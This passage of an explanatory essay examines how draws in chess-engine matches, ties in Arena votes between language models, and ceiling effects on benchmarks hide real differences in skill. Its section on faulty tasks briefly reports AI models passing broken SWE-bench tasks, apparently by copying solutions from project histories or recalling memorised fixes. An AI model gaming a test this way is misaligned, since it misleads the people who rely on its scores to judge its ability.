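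In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, H. G. Muller had already suggested that the falling returns might come from the rising draw rate, and Adam Hair agreed. Hair had run the engine Gaviota against itself with a fixed limit on positions searched per move, twice as high for one side as for the other. As the smaller limit rose from 2,000 positions to 128,000, the gain from doubling fell from 194 Elo points to 124. With draws left out, it fell only from 265 to 245, equivalent to a drop in the win-loss ratio from 4.6 to 4.1.

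Hair's results look like an almost pure artefact, and Komodo's first five matches look much the same. But Gaviota may never have reached the range where the win-loss ratio starts to drop, because its 128,000 positions are a small fraction of a second's work for a modern engine, whereas Komodo had 50 seconds a move at the end.

Some testers would drop draws from the ratings altogether. Blass (2021), in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, proposed treating a drawn game as unfinished and playing another until somebody wins. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on Komodo, replied that such ratings were already called WILO, for wins and losses, and that under them the gains from extra time would not shrink and might even grow. But in Komodo's own results, the gain per doubling of thinking time, calculated from decisive games only, falls from 355 points to 254, a much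 gentler decline than in ordinary Elo.

Muller's deeper objection was that a match full of draws only measures who blunders less often, and no formula can recover other differences in the quality of play. In *Ways to avoid "Draw Death" in Computer Chess*, he imagined two players. A plays perfectly except that it blunders away a piece once in 10,000 moves. B never blunders, but gives up a hundredth of a pawn with every move. From a balanced start, B's small errors never add up to a loss, so over a thousand games B wins ten and draws the rest. If the games start on the border between a draw and a win, B's small errors lose it points in nearly every game, and A wins the match by 742.5 to 257.5.

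Kai Laskos, a physicist who has published many such tests, thought the example almost absurd. In his data, the errors of strong and weak engines had distributions with similar shapes but different scales, so the engine that did better from uneven openings would usually do better from balanced ones too. Muller replied that this conclusion depended entirely on the far tail of the distribution, which Laskos had assumed rather than measured. Muller is right that the win-loss ratio can mislead when two engines make different kinds of mistakes. This is less of a concern for Komodo, because the same program played both sides and only its thinking time differed.

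Attempts to extrapolate this decline to a final ceiling have gone badly. Forum member Ajedrecista fitted a curve to the Komodo results and predicted gains of 33, 20, 11 and 7 points from the next four doublings, but the curve was already 19 points too high at the last measured doubling. In the same thread, *Doubling of time control*, Laskos estimated that once Komodo reached 3,700 to 3,800 on the CCRL list, a widely used engine ranking, doubling would stop helping it and its games against itself would all be drawn. By November 2020 Stockfish 12 stood at about 3,700, and Laskos withdrew his general claims. He now wrote that the gain from doubling depended on the openings, the pool of opponents and how the rating formula treated draws. He also doubted that a perfect engine would have a single limiting rating, because an engine that set traps could keep gaining points against fallible opponents.

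### Counting the games needed

Testers often need to know something more practical than the size of a lead, namely how many games it takes to detect. *Normalized Elo* measures this. It takes a player's average score per game, subtracts one half, and divides by the standard deviation of a single result:

(score − ½) / √(w + d/4 − score²)

Here w is the share of games won and d is the share drawn. Multiplying the result by a constant makes it resemble a familiar rating. The number of games needed to detect a lead is inversely proportional to the square of this normalized value, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many games.

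A player who scores 50.5 percent has a lead of 3.5 Elo points. If no games are drawn, it takes about 38,000 games for that lead to reach 1.96 standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Draws shrink leads, but they also make results much less noisy, so if the player wins one game in a hundred and draws the rest, the same 3.5-point lead reaches the threshold in only about 380 games.

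Ed Schröder, a veteran chess programmer, brought up the second case in the "Draw Death" thread. He felt that 100 wins and 9,900 draws should earn a much higher rating than one win and 99 draws. Álvaro Begué explained that the two records show the same average superiority, and the longer match only makes it more certain. Both records have the same normalized Elo because the measure describes a single game.

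For Komodo, the quantity in the formula falls from 0.66 in the first match to 0.32 in the last, a drop of 52 percent. By the same calculation, about nine games were enough to detect the advantage of double time in the first match, and about 38 were needed in the last. That increase is smaller than the 65 percent fall in Elo would suggest.

Stockfish's developers use normalized Elo when they test proposed changes to the engine. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the expected length of a test then depends only on the differences they want to distinguish, not on the draw rate or the choice of openings. This makes normalized Elo good for planning tests, but it is less suited to comparing skill across conditions, because changing the openings can alter both the stronger engine's lead and the noise in the results. The developers also score games in pairs, with five possible results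 from two losses to two wins, which accounts for openings that favour one colour and saves a good deal of computing.

### Stockfish 14, Dragon and nine weaker engines

Komodo 9.3 is an old engine, and both its successor Dragon and Stockfish have since adopted small neural networks to evaluate positions. Schröder repeated the experiment with Stockfish 14 and Dragon 2.5 in *Stockfish and Dragon time odds matches* (October 2021). He ran the engines on one core from balanced openings, starting at an average of one second a move.

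| Seconds per move | Stockfish 14 gain | Stockfish 14 draws | Dragon 2.5 gain | Dragon 2.5 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 38 | 84.1% | 52 | 75.8% |
| 4 against 2 | 35 | 83.4% | 43 | 80.0% |
| 8 against 4 | 15 | 88.4% | 35 | 81.0% |
| 16 against 8 | 24 | 89.2% | 24 | 91.9% |

At 24 Elo points per doubling, r is about 0.2, close to the hypothetical bottom row of the conversion table. When Schröder gave Stockfish 14 sixteen times as long as an identical copy, it scored 66.8 percent, and Dragon scored 74.4 percent. Uri Blass gave one side ten times as long in games between copies of a development version of Stockfish on seven cores, playing each of White's twenty possible first moves twice. The side with more time won 3 games, all with Black, and drew 37.

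Kaufman predicted in the same discussion that the win-loss ratio might rise with more time even as the Elo gain fell. Schröder's later matches had too few decisive games to test this, but his larger time handicaps provide some evidence. Stockfish won 5.1 games for every loss with twice the time, 15 with four times and 19 with eight times. If each doubling had multiplied the ratio equally, eight times the time would have given about 134. The figure of 19 is based on only seven losses, so the true ratio could easily be 10 or 35, but it is very unlikely to be 134. The second and third doublings therefore raised the ratio less than the first, even with draws left out.

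Schröder also doubled the thinking time of nine weaker engines and lists the results on his site, rebel13.nl. The ratios in this selection follow from the scores and draw rates.

| Engine | Approximate rating | Gain, 2 seconds against 1 | Draws | Win-loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | 38 | 84.1% | 5.1 |
| Dragon 2.5 | 3,650 | 52 | 75.8% | 4.1 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | 88 | 65.0% | 6.1 |
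| Clover 2.4 | 3,200 | 112 | 58.1% | 7.5 |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2,900 | 120 | 45.8% | 4.4 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | 121 | 39.2% | 3.6 |
| Zevra 2.4 | 2,600 | 101 | 47.5% | 3.5 |

Schröder concluded that weaker engines benefit most from extra time, which is true in Elo points. Fruit gained three times as much as Stockfish 14, an engine rated about a thousand points higher, but Stockfish 14 had the higher win-loss ratio. Under the threshold model, which accounts for draws, the underlying gain is roughly 150 points for both. The difference between their Elo gains at this speed therefore seems to come almost entirely from draws. Engines in the middle of the list did better than either on both measures, so extra time doesn't simply help less as an engine gets stronger.

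### The same engines from two sets of openings

If draws hide part of an engine's lead, openings that produce fewer draws should show more of it. The Stockfish project's page *Useful data* includes a test of this, in which Stockfish 17 played Stockfish 14 from balanced openings and from openings that favour one side, at both 10 and 60 seconds a game. Each condition had 35,840 pairs of games.

| Openings | Seconds per game | Elo lead of Stockfish 17 | Pairs won for each pair lost |
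|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 | 108 | 31 |
| Balanced | 60 | 72 | 103 |
| Uneven | 10 | 165 | 65 |
| Uneven | 60 | 164 | 156 |

When both sides got six times as much thinking time, Stockfish 17's lead shrank by a third in games from balanced openings and stayed the same in games from uneven ones. Its lead grew in both cases when results were counted in pairs of games.

The project's own remedy is *normalized game pair Elo*, which is 100 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, with a 2–0 result counting double. It differs from the normalized Elo that sets the length of tests. It depends much less on the openings than ordinary Elo does. At 60 seconds, it gives Stockfish 17 a lead of 205 from balanced openings and 221 from uneven ones, compared with 72 and 164 in ordinary Elo.

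The same test included matches in which Stockfish 14 had up to eight times as much thinking time as its successor. The improvement in its results shows the effect of eightfold time on each measure.

| Openings and measure | Value of eightfold time from 10 seconds | From 60 seconds | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, Elo | 123 | 64 | 48% |
| Uneven, Elo | 183 | 118 | 36% |
| Balanced, game pair Elo | 193 | 157 | 19% |
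| Uneven, game pair Elo | 202 | 171 | 15% |

The two kinds of Elo have different scales, so only the percentages are comparable. As with Komodo, extra time loses value, but ordinary Elo from balanced openings greatly exaggerates the loss. It also exaggerates the loss in value of extra processors. In an older test on the same page, Stockfish on eight threads led Stockfish on one thread by 327 Elo points at 10 seconds and by 179 at 60, but it lost under 1 percent of the games at either speed.

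Software progress can also be measured by how much extra time an older program needs to match a newer one. At 10 seconds a game, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play on equal terms. This fits the Stockfish project's claim, when it released version 17, that users could analyse games at least six times faster with no loss of quality. At 60 seconds, the project puts the factor at 16, but that seems to be an extrapolation, because the listed matches stop at eight times as long, with Stockfish 17 still ahead. Even so, Stockfish 14 clearly needed a larger multiple of Stockfish 17's time in the longer games.

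### Ratings at three speeds

Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions of Stockfish at three speeds, using the same type of processor and the same set of openings. The figures date from March 2026.

| Version | Released | 8 seconds a game | 60 seconds | 144 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | January 2020 | 3,158 | 3,383 | 3,440 |
| 12 | September 2020 | 3,326 | 3,488 | 3,530 |
| 14 | July 2021 | 3,409 | 3,556 | 3,563 |
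| 16 | June 2023 | 3,515 | 3,607 | 3,621 |
| 17 | September 2024 | 3,522 | 3,617 | 3,638 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 3,553 | 3,627 | 3,665 |

From version 11 to version 18, Stockfish gained 395 points at the shortest control, 244 at the middle one and 225 at the longest. These gains alone can't show whether six years of work helped less in slow games or whether draws hid more of the improvement there. The match between versions 14 and 17 helps separate these explanations, because the index also rates both versions. The index gives version 17 a lead of 113 points at 8 seconds and 61 at 60 seconds, close to the 108 and 72 that Stockfish's developers measured from balanced openings at nearly the same speeds. In the developers' match, the count of pairs rose at the slower speed while the rating lead fell, so at least that part of the shrinkage looks like an effect of draws. The index's ratings can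 be compared only within each column, because ratings at different speeds may have different reference points. The gap between 3,553 and 3,665 may therefore not be what version 18 gains from extra time.

Engines have kept improving at this level. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points on version 17, according to its announcement, and won four game pairs for every one it lost. Version 17 had gained up to 46 points on version 16 and won up to 4.5 pairs for every one it lost. At its longest time control, the index shows gains of only 17 points for version 18 and 27 for version 17.

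### Levelling off without draws

Hex has no draws, so shrinking gains there can't come from counting draws as half points. In Andy Jones's 2021 experiments on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, more training compute brought steady gains on every board size until the programs reached perfect play. Adding one row and one column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven.

Jones also measured how far thinking time can replace training. A program with ten times its rival's training compute could match that rival using about a fifteenth of the compute during play, down to the smallest possible search. In Hex, as in Neumann and Gros's Connect Four, the stronger side's advantage disappeared as play approached perfection.

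A rating can also level off well before perfect play. In a 2024 study of AlphaZero by Neumann and Gros, making the networks larger stopped improving play in checkers and in oware, a West African board game, and some larger networks played worse than smaller ones. In these games, unlike in Connect Four, positions from the end of the game were among the most common in the training data. The larger networks seem to have learned those positions better at the expense of early positions that mattered more. Someone who saw only the ratings could have mistaken this plateau for perfect play. Jones could rule out that mistake, as could Neumann and Gros in Connect Four, because perfect players existed for comparison. Chess has none for positions with more than seven pieces, so even if Stockfish gained nothing from extra time, its ratings could not show whether it played perfectly or still made mistakes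 that more time did not fix.

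## What does a tie between two language models show?

Two language models tie when the person comparing their answers declines to pick one, which people do for many reasons, whereas two chess engines draw when neither makes a losing mistake. Most public evidence on ties between language models comes from Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models side by side, and chooses the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad". According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names only after the vote, and votes from people who already know the names don't count towards the ranking.

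After voting, visitors can continue the conversation with two new models. If the last vote had a winner, both new models receive the winning answer as context, as LMArena (2025) explained when it released 140,000 votes. After a tie, each new model continues from the answer on its own side, so the next vote partly compares text that neither model wrote. About three in ten votes come from these later rounds.

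### Ways to score a tie

Arena rates models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which allows only for wins and losses. *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code LMArena published, uses the same formula. The simplest way to include a tie is to count it as half a win for each model, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) lists this as Arena's method. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls this approach a "common heuristic" and recommends formulas that give ties their own probability.

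Scoring methods differ on whether a vote for "both are bad" counts as a tie. A discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Human level representation?*, quotes scoring code that gives each model half a point for such a vote, the same as for a tie. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of LMArena's 2025 votes, gives each model half a point for a tie but none for a "both are bad" vote.

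Statisticians had worked out formulas for ties by 1970. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) sets two of them side by side. Let a and b be the strengths of models A and B. Rao and Kupper's formula, from 1967, has a threshold κ of at least 1:

- chance that A wins = a / (a + κb)
- chance that B wins = b / (κa + b)
- chance of a tie = (κ² − 1)ab / ((a + κb)(κa + b))

This is a threshold model of the kind that Jia and colleagues describe, and a larger κ means a wider threshold. Davidson's formula, from 1970, has a tie parameter ν instead:

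- chance that A wins = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))
- chance that B wins = b / (a + b + ν√(ab))
- chance of a tie = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that Davidson wanted the ratio of wins to losses to equal the ratio of strengths, regardless of the number of ties. Rao and Kupper's formula doesn't have this property.

TrueSkill, a rating system first designed for matching players on Xbox Live, uses a draw margin. It treats each side's performance as a random value from a bell curve around its rating, and predicts a tie if the two performances differ by less than the margin. The margin is nearly the same idea as Rao and Kupper's threshold, though TrueSkill also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

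The comparison sets each model so that two equally strong competitors tie a third of the time, which requires κ = 2 in Rao and Kupper's model and ν = 1 in Davidson's. A is four times as strong as B, with a = 4 and b = 1. In Davidson's formula, √(ab) is 2 and the denominator is 7, so A wins 4/7 of the votes, B wins 1/7, and 2/7 are ties. In Rao and Kupper's, A wins 2/3, B wins 1/9, and 2/9 are ties. The TrueSkill row assumes that the ratings are known exactly and that A would win 80 percent of votes if the draw margin were zero.

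| Formula | A wins | Ties | B wins | A's win-loss ratio | A's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 80% | none | 20% | 4 | 0.80 |
| Davidson | 57% | 29% | 14% | 4 | 0.71 |
| Rao-Kupper | 67% | 22% | 11% | 6 | 0.78 |
| TrueSkill | 66% | 24% | 10% | 6.5 | 0.78 |

The choice of how to treat ties matters just as much when converting votes to ratings. Suppose model A has 40 wins, 20 ties and 10 losses against model B. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a lead of 159 Elo points. For the same 70 votes, Rao and Kupper's formula gives a lead of 181 points and Davidson's gives 241.

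The order of a leaderboard is less sensitive to how ties are treated. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that if every competitor meets every other equally often, Davidson's formula gives the same ranking as awarding two points for a win and one for a tie. Arena's pairings aren't that balanced, but Bakshi and colleagues found that a correction that models ties explicitly still barely changed its order, although it predicted votes better.

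With κ and ν fixed, both formulas make the chance of a tie depend only on the ratio of the two strengths. If both models became ten times stronger, they would tie as often as before. This is wrong for chess, where Komodo's matches against itself showed that stronger players draw more often. A version for chess would need a tie parameter that grows with the players' strength.

### Easy prompts and level models

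Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, asked whether ties between language models indicate equal ability. They used three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 comparisons among 55 text models, 24,000 among 13 systems that search the web, and 30,000 among 17 models that read images. Roughly 30 to 40 percent of the comparisons in each set were ties.

The researchers went through the battles in each set in chronological order. Before each battle, a rating system predicted a win, a loss or a tie from the two models' current ratings, then updated those ratings after the actual vote. They did this with Elo, Bradley-Terry, TrueSkill and Glicko-2, a relative of Elo that tracks the uncertainty of each rating. They then repeated the process without updating the ratings after ties, but still counted ties when scoring the predictions.

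Skipping those updates improved accuracy by an average of 3.0 percent for Elo, 1.1 percent for Bradley-Terry, 0.7 percent for Glicko-2 and 0.5 percent for TrueSkill. Skipping the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

These are relative gains on a low base. Elo's accuracy on the search battles, for instance, rose from 43.9 to 45.0 percent. But a tie update pulls two ratings together, so if ties were good evidence that two models are close, leaving them out should have made the predictions worse. Some of the gain may come from scale, because ratings spread out when ties no longer pull them together, and that changes how often the system predicts a tie. The systems also got better at predicting the winner when there was one, by a median of 0.7 percent. That prediction depends only on which model has the higher rating, so scale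 can't explain all of the gain.

Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, score 3,000 of the prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. Almost any model can answer a very easy question, and two models that answer an objective question correctly will give the same answer. The gap between the two models' ratings barely predicted ties across the 106,000 battles. Only the tenth of battles with the widest gaps differed noticeably, tying at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate.

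The same two language models may tie when asked for the capital of France but clearly differ when asked for a short story. Chess from balanced openings is quite different, because draws become more common as both engines improve. The nearest chess equivalent of a prompt is the opening, but championship organisers choose openings to produce winners, while Arena's visitors ask whatever they like.

The prompt effect is also smaller than the contrast suggests. If the usual tie rate is 35 percent, a factor of 1.37 raises it to 48 percent, so about half of the votes on the easiest prompts would still have a winner. Prompts rated 1 to 5 for difficulty didn't differ significantly from the average. A single language model rated the prompts, and Tang and colleagues did not check its ratings against human ones. The text models in their study, from Llama 3.1 to GPT-4o, are also well behind today's.

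### Conflicting evidence on closeness

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that closely matched models tied more often, using data from the same website. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4 percent, rising to 21.1 percent for pairs in which neither model won much more often than the other. Across pairs, the tie rate had a correlation of −0.575 with the margin between the two models, whereas Tang and colleagues found almost no link.

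The two studies may be counting different kinds of votes as ties. In LMArena's published breakdown of Chatbot Arena votes, 16 percent were plain ties and another 16 percent were "both are bad". The 30 to 40 percent in Tang and colleagues' data makes sense only if it includes both kinds, while a median of 11.4 percent looks more like plain ties alone. Two models of similar quality may well produce many plain ties. A "both are bad" vote depends more on whether either answer was good enough, so including such votes could weaken the link between ties and similar quality. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

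Counting plain ties together with votes that reject both answers could hide part of the effect of difficulty. Both answers may be good on an easy prompt and bad on a hard one, so the total could stay the same while the share of each kind of vote changes. LMArena's *WebDev Arena*, which describes a separate arena where models build web applications, supports this. Only 7.8 percent of the votes there were plain ties, half the rate on Chatbot Arena, but 18 percent rejected both applications. LMArena thinks that web applications are easier to tell apart than chat answers. It attributes many of the rejections to failures such as code that relies on a software library that doesn't exist.

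### Near-copies

A third influence on ties is the similarity of the two answers. Bakshi and colleagues sorted 1.8 million Arena votes by how closely the models were related. Two versions of the same model tied in 44 percent of votes, and two sizes from the same generation in 43 percent, compared with 35 percent for unrelated models. Related models are usually close in strength, but most of the difference in tie rates remained when the researchers compared pairs with similar gaps in score. Pairs whose answers used similar wording also tied more often.

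When voters picked a winner between related models, they agreed more often than the models' ratings implied. Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3 percent. For versions of the same model, Bakshi and colleagues estimate that votes were 1.37 times as lopsided as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, which would raise a predicted win rate of 70 percent to 76 percent.

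Choice theorists have expected something like this since 1960, when the economist Gérard Debreu imagined a choice between two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener compares the few details that differ and usually picks the better recording. A choice between either recording and something quite different depends more on taste.

A company that tests a new model against its predecessor may therefore see many ties and a small rating lead, even though the voters who noticed a difference favoured the new model fairly consistently. Counting ties as half wins hides much of that consistency and reduces the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.19. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on how ties are counted. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gives less precise estimates in the same direction.

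### Have ties become more common?

If language models behaved like chess engines, they should have tied more often as they improved. The best evidence is in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analyzes 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It includes only models that stayed unchanged, such as dated versions that companies promise not to alter. For the same pair of models, the share of plain ties didn't change over time. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and the share of votes with a winner fell correspondingly. The "both are bad" share rose in each of fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, from 15.5 percent overall in 2023 to 23.3 percent in 2024.

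The rise persisted when Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, which suggests that harder prompts did not cause it. It also appeared among votes from the same internet address on the same pair of models. They attribute the rise to people expecting more as they got used to better models.

For a given pair of models, the share of votes that were decisive fell in 2024, but the stronger model's share of those decisive votes showed no trend, so voters who picked a winner still agreed on which model was better. A rating that counts ties and "both are bad" votes as half wins would wrongly show the models converging. For example, if the stronger model wins 70 percent of decisive votes and a fifth of all votes are plain ties, a rise in "both are bad" votes from 15.5 to 23.3 percent of all votes would cut its lead from 92 Elo points to 80.

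Across the whole site, rising standards roughly offset the models' progress. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score 78 percent against an average one from May 2023, a gain of about 220 Elo points. Yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4 percent of the total at the start and 20.6 percent at the end.

No published series appears to follow tie rates after August 2024. Unchanged pairs also don't show how often each year's leading models tie with each other, which is the most important comparison for the frontier. Published totals for particular periods are all near a third of votes, but they cover different models and sometimes different kinds of vote. So there is no good evidence on whether ties between leading language models have become more common. LMArena's 2025 release records plain ties and rejections separately, so anyone could extend the count to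 July 2025.

### Level in general, apart with experts

Even without tie rates, Arena has some evidence that ordinary prompts hide differences between leading models. In November 2025 it introduced a ranking based only on the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares this ranking with the general one, using data from December 1, 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460 points in the general ranking and 1,545 on expert prompts, while xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1,465 and 1,440. Under the Elo formula, Opus's expected score against Grok rises from 49 percent in the general ranking to 65 percent on expert prompts.

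LMArena picked this pair as an illustration, and Opus 4.5 had the largest expert advantage of the 139 models analyzed, so most gaps will have grown less or even shrunk. Experts may also want different things from an answer, in which case the larger gap could reflect a different kind of ability rather than a more accurate measure of the same one. LMArena doesn't say how many expert votes were ties, so it's unclear whether experts chose a winner more often or agreed more when they did.

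To show uncertainty, Arena now gives each model its own rank and a range of ranks it could plausibly hold. Models with overlapping ranges may be level on the leaderboard even if voters rarely call a tie between them. More votes usually narrow the ranges, but they don't make any one voter more likely to see a difference.

### What the judge can see

Voters differ in how reliably they recognise the better model. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each judge a number that multiplies the rating gap between two models. If a judge with a value of 1 picks the better model 80 percent of the time, a judge with a value of 0.5 will pick it 67 percent of the time, and a judge with a value of 0 will pick at random. Judges with negative values tend to prefer the weaker model. This number is the exponent r from contest models, except that each judge has their own. If an arena's voters became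 less discerning, its results would be less decisive even if the models stayed the same. Chen and colleagues found no sign of this in 2024, since the stronger model's share of decisive votes held steady.

People also respond to presentation. One of two equally correct answers may win because it has clearer headings. Arena uses a method called style control to adjust ratings for the length and formatting of answers, because both sway votes. The adjusted ratings don't show how those voters would have judged the content alone.

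How often two models tie can depend heavily on what the judge is asked. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of automated judges in several languages, includes human comparisons of the same pairs of answers on separate criteria. In English, annotators called 13.8 percent of pairs a tie on overall quality, 52.4 percent on relevance and 85.7 percent on truthfulness. The rate also varied by language, from 2 percent in Hindi to 33.5 percent in Urdu on overall quality. A tie on truthfulness may mean that both answers were true, or that the annotator missed an error in one of them. As models take on questions that their users can't answer themselves, missed errors could become a more common cause of ties and of wins for the wrong model.

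## What happens to measured differences when a test fills up?

Many tests of language models have answers that a computer can check, so the results do not depend on a voter's taste. Ties are still common, because two strong models will both solve the easy tasks, and any two models will both fail a task that has no valid solution. As such tasks make up more of a test, the models' scores get closer. This is a *ceiling effect*, the loss of measurable difference when both competitors score near the highest mark the test allows.

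### Two models one logit apart

The standard account of test scores comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. In his model, the chance of solving a task depends only on ability minus difficulty:

chance of solving = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Ability is measured in logits, and each extra logit multiplies the odds of solving any task by e, or about 2.7. This is the Elo formula with the task as the opponent, and one logit equals 174 Elo points.

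Take two models one logit apart, and give them first a set of medium tasks and then a set that is four logits easier.

| | Medium tasks | Easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model's score | 50% | 98.2% |
| Stronger model's score | 73% | 99.3% |
| Tasks only the stronger model solves | 36.6% | 1.8% |
| Tasks only the weaker model solves | 13.4% | 0.7% |
| Tasks with the same result for both | 50% | 98% |
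| Ratio of the two kinds of one-sided task | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The gap in score falls from 23 points to 1, although neither model has changed. The ratio in the last row stays the same because it equals the stronger model's odds of success divided by the weaker model's, which in the Rasch model depends only on the difference in ability. This ratio corresponds to the win-loss ratio in chess, and tasks on which both models get the same result correspond to draws.

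The number of tasks needed to see the difference does change. With a ratio of 2.7, it takes about 18 one-sided tasks for the stronger model's lead to reach 1.96 standard errors. A test would normally need 36 medium tasks to supply them, or about 740 easy ones, which is more than many well-known tests contain.

A test that is too hard also shrinks the measured difference between models, because both fail most tasks. If the tasks were four logits harder than the medium set, the weaker model would solve 1.8 percent and the stronger one 4.7 percent, so they would tie again on most tasks.

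Real results show the same pattern. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists task-by-task results for Anthropic's model at two levels of reasoning effort. The two settings gave different results on only one of 400 public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the older and easier test. They differed on about ten of the 120 public puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and the higher setting solved most of those.

The Rasch model assumes that tasks differ only in difficulty and that models fail independently. Language models trained on similar data probably share weaknesses, which would produce more ties than the formula predicts.

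### Faulty tasks lower the ceiling

The table treats 100 percent as the highest possible score. Three audits in 2026 found tests whose real limit was well below that, because some tasks marked correct answers as wrong.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repairs to real software, each graded by automatic tests that the model can't see. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having experts remove defective tasks from an earlier collection, but many defects remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks, or about 82. One task's tests required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned. Another task described one bug, but its tests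 also checked repairs to two others.

If nobody could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. That rise would have closed more than two thirds of the gap to the highest possible score, though it looks slow when measured against 100 percent.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, worth 6 points on the full test. Its researchers also probed three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem for certain tasks, so they must have seen some of the material in training. A higher score near the top of this test may therefore reflect better memory of the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

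That recommendation didn't last. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human supervision judged 200 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. A separate audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable.

By OpenAI's counts, a model that failed every broken task could score at most 66 to 73 percent. The best pass rate had reached 80.3 percent, so the leading model must have passed many broken tasks. It may have passed some because the tests were too lax, since OpenAI found tests that accepted incomplete repairs. Copying is another possible explanation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some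 models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Both faults raise scores, while overly strict tests lower them, so the net effect on a comparison of two models is hard to guess.

Even in mathematics, where answers are clearer, the answer key can be wrong. FrontierMath is a set of difficult unpublished problems run by Epoch AI, a research organisation, with support from OpenAI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level mathematics. Epoch released a second version in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42 percent of problems. Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If each of those errors caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, the highest legitimate score on the old Tier 4 was 62 percent. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the corrections raised all scores but left the rankings mostly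 unchanged.

Faulty tasks can hide a difference even when two models score well below 100 percent. Suppose 16 percent of tasks are impossible, and two models solve 98 and 99 percent of the rest. They would score about 82 and 83 percent overall. A reader would see plenty of room for improvement and conclude that the models are about equally good, although one fails twice as many of the solvable tasks as the other.

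### A gap reopens on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, use abstract puzzles that people find easy. In the first two versions, the model infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the first version's private tasks, and between them solved them all. The third version consists of small games with no instructions. The player must work out the goal and rules by acting, and the score depends on both finishing and the number of actions taken.

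The table compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Claude Opus 5. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can do and what it remembers.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Difference in points | 1.0 | 4.6 | 32.5 |
| Difference in logits | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

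On the first test alone, the models look level. The ceiling explains part of the growth in the gap between them, but apparently not all, because the gap also grows in logits. If Astra led by the same half logit on every test, it would score about 42 percent on ARC-AGI-3, or 12 points more than Opus 5. Its actual lead there is 20 points larger, and the ceiling does not explain that difference.

ARC-AGI-1 may be too full to measure the lead. If Astra had scored half a point lower, the difference would be 0.2 logits, and if it had scored half a point higher, the difference would be 0.9. Astra may also be especially good at exploring unfamiliar games. A score that counts actions doesn't fit the Rasch model exactly, so the logits in the last column are only a rough guide.

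The testing conditions also differed. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 in late July and Astra in early September. For lack of time, it ran Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at High effort, while Astra scored 62.7 percent at maximum effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 54.8 percent for Astra at High effort, which would reduce the difference to 25 points. Neither comparison is perfect, because effort settings from different companies may not be equivalent.

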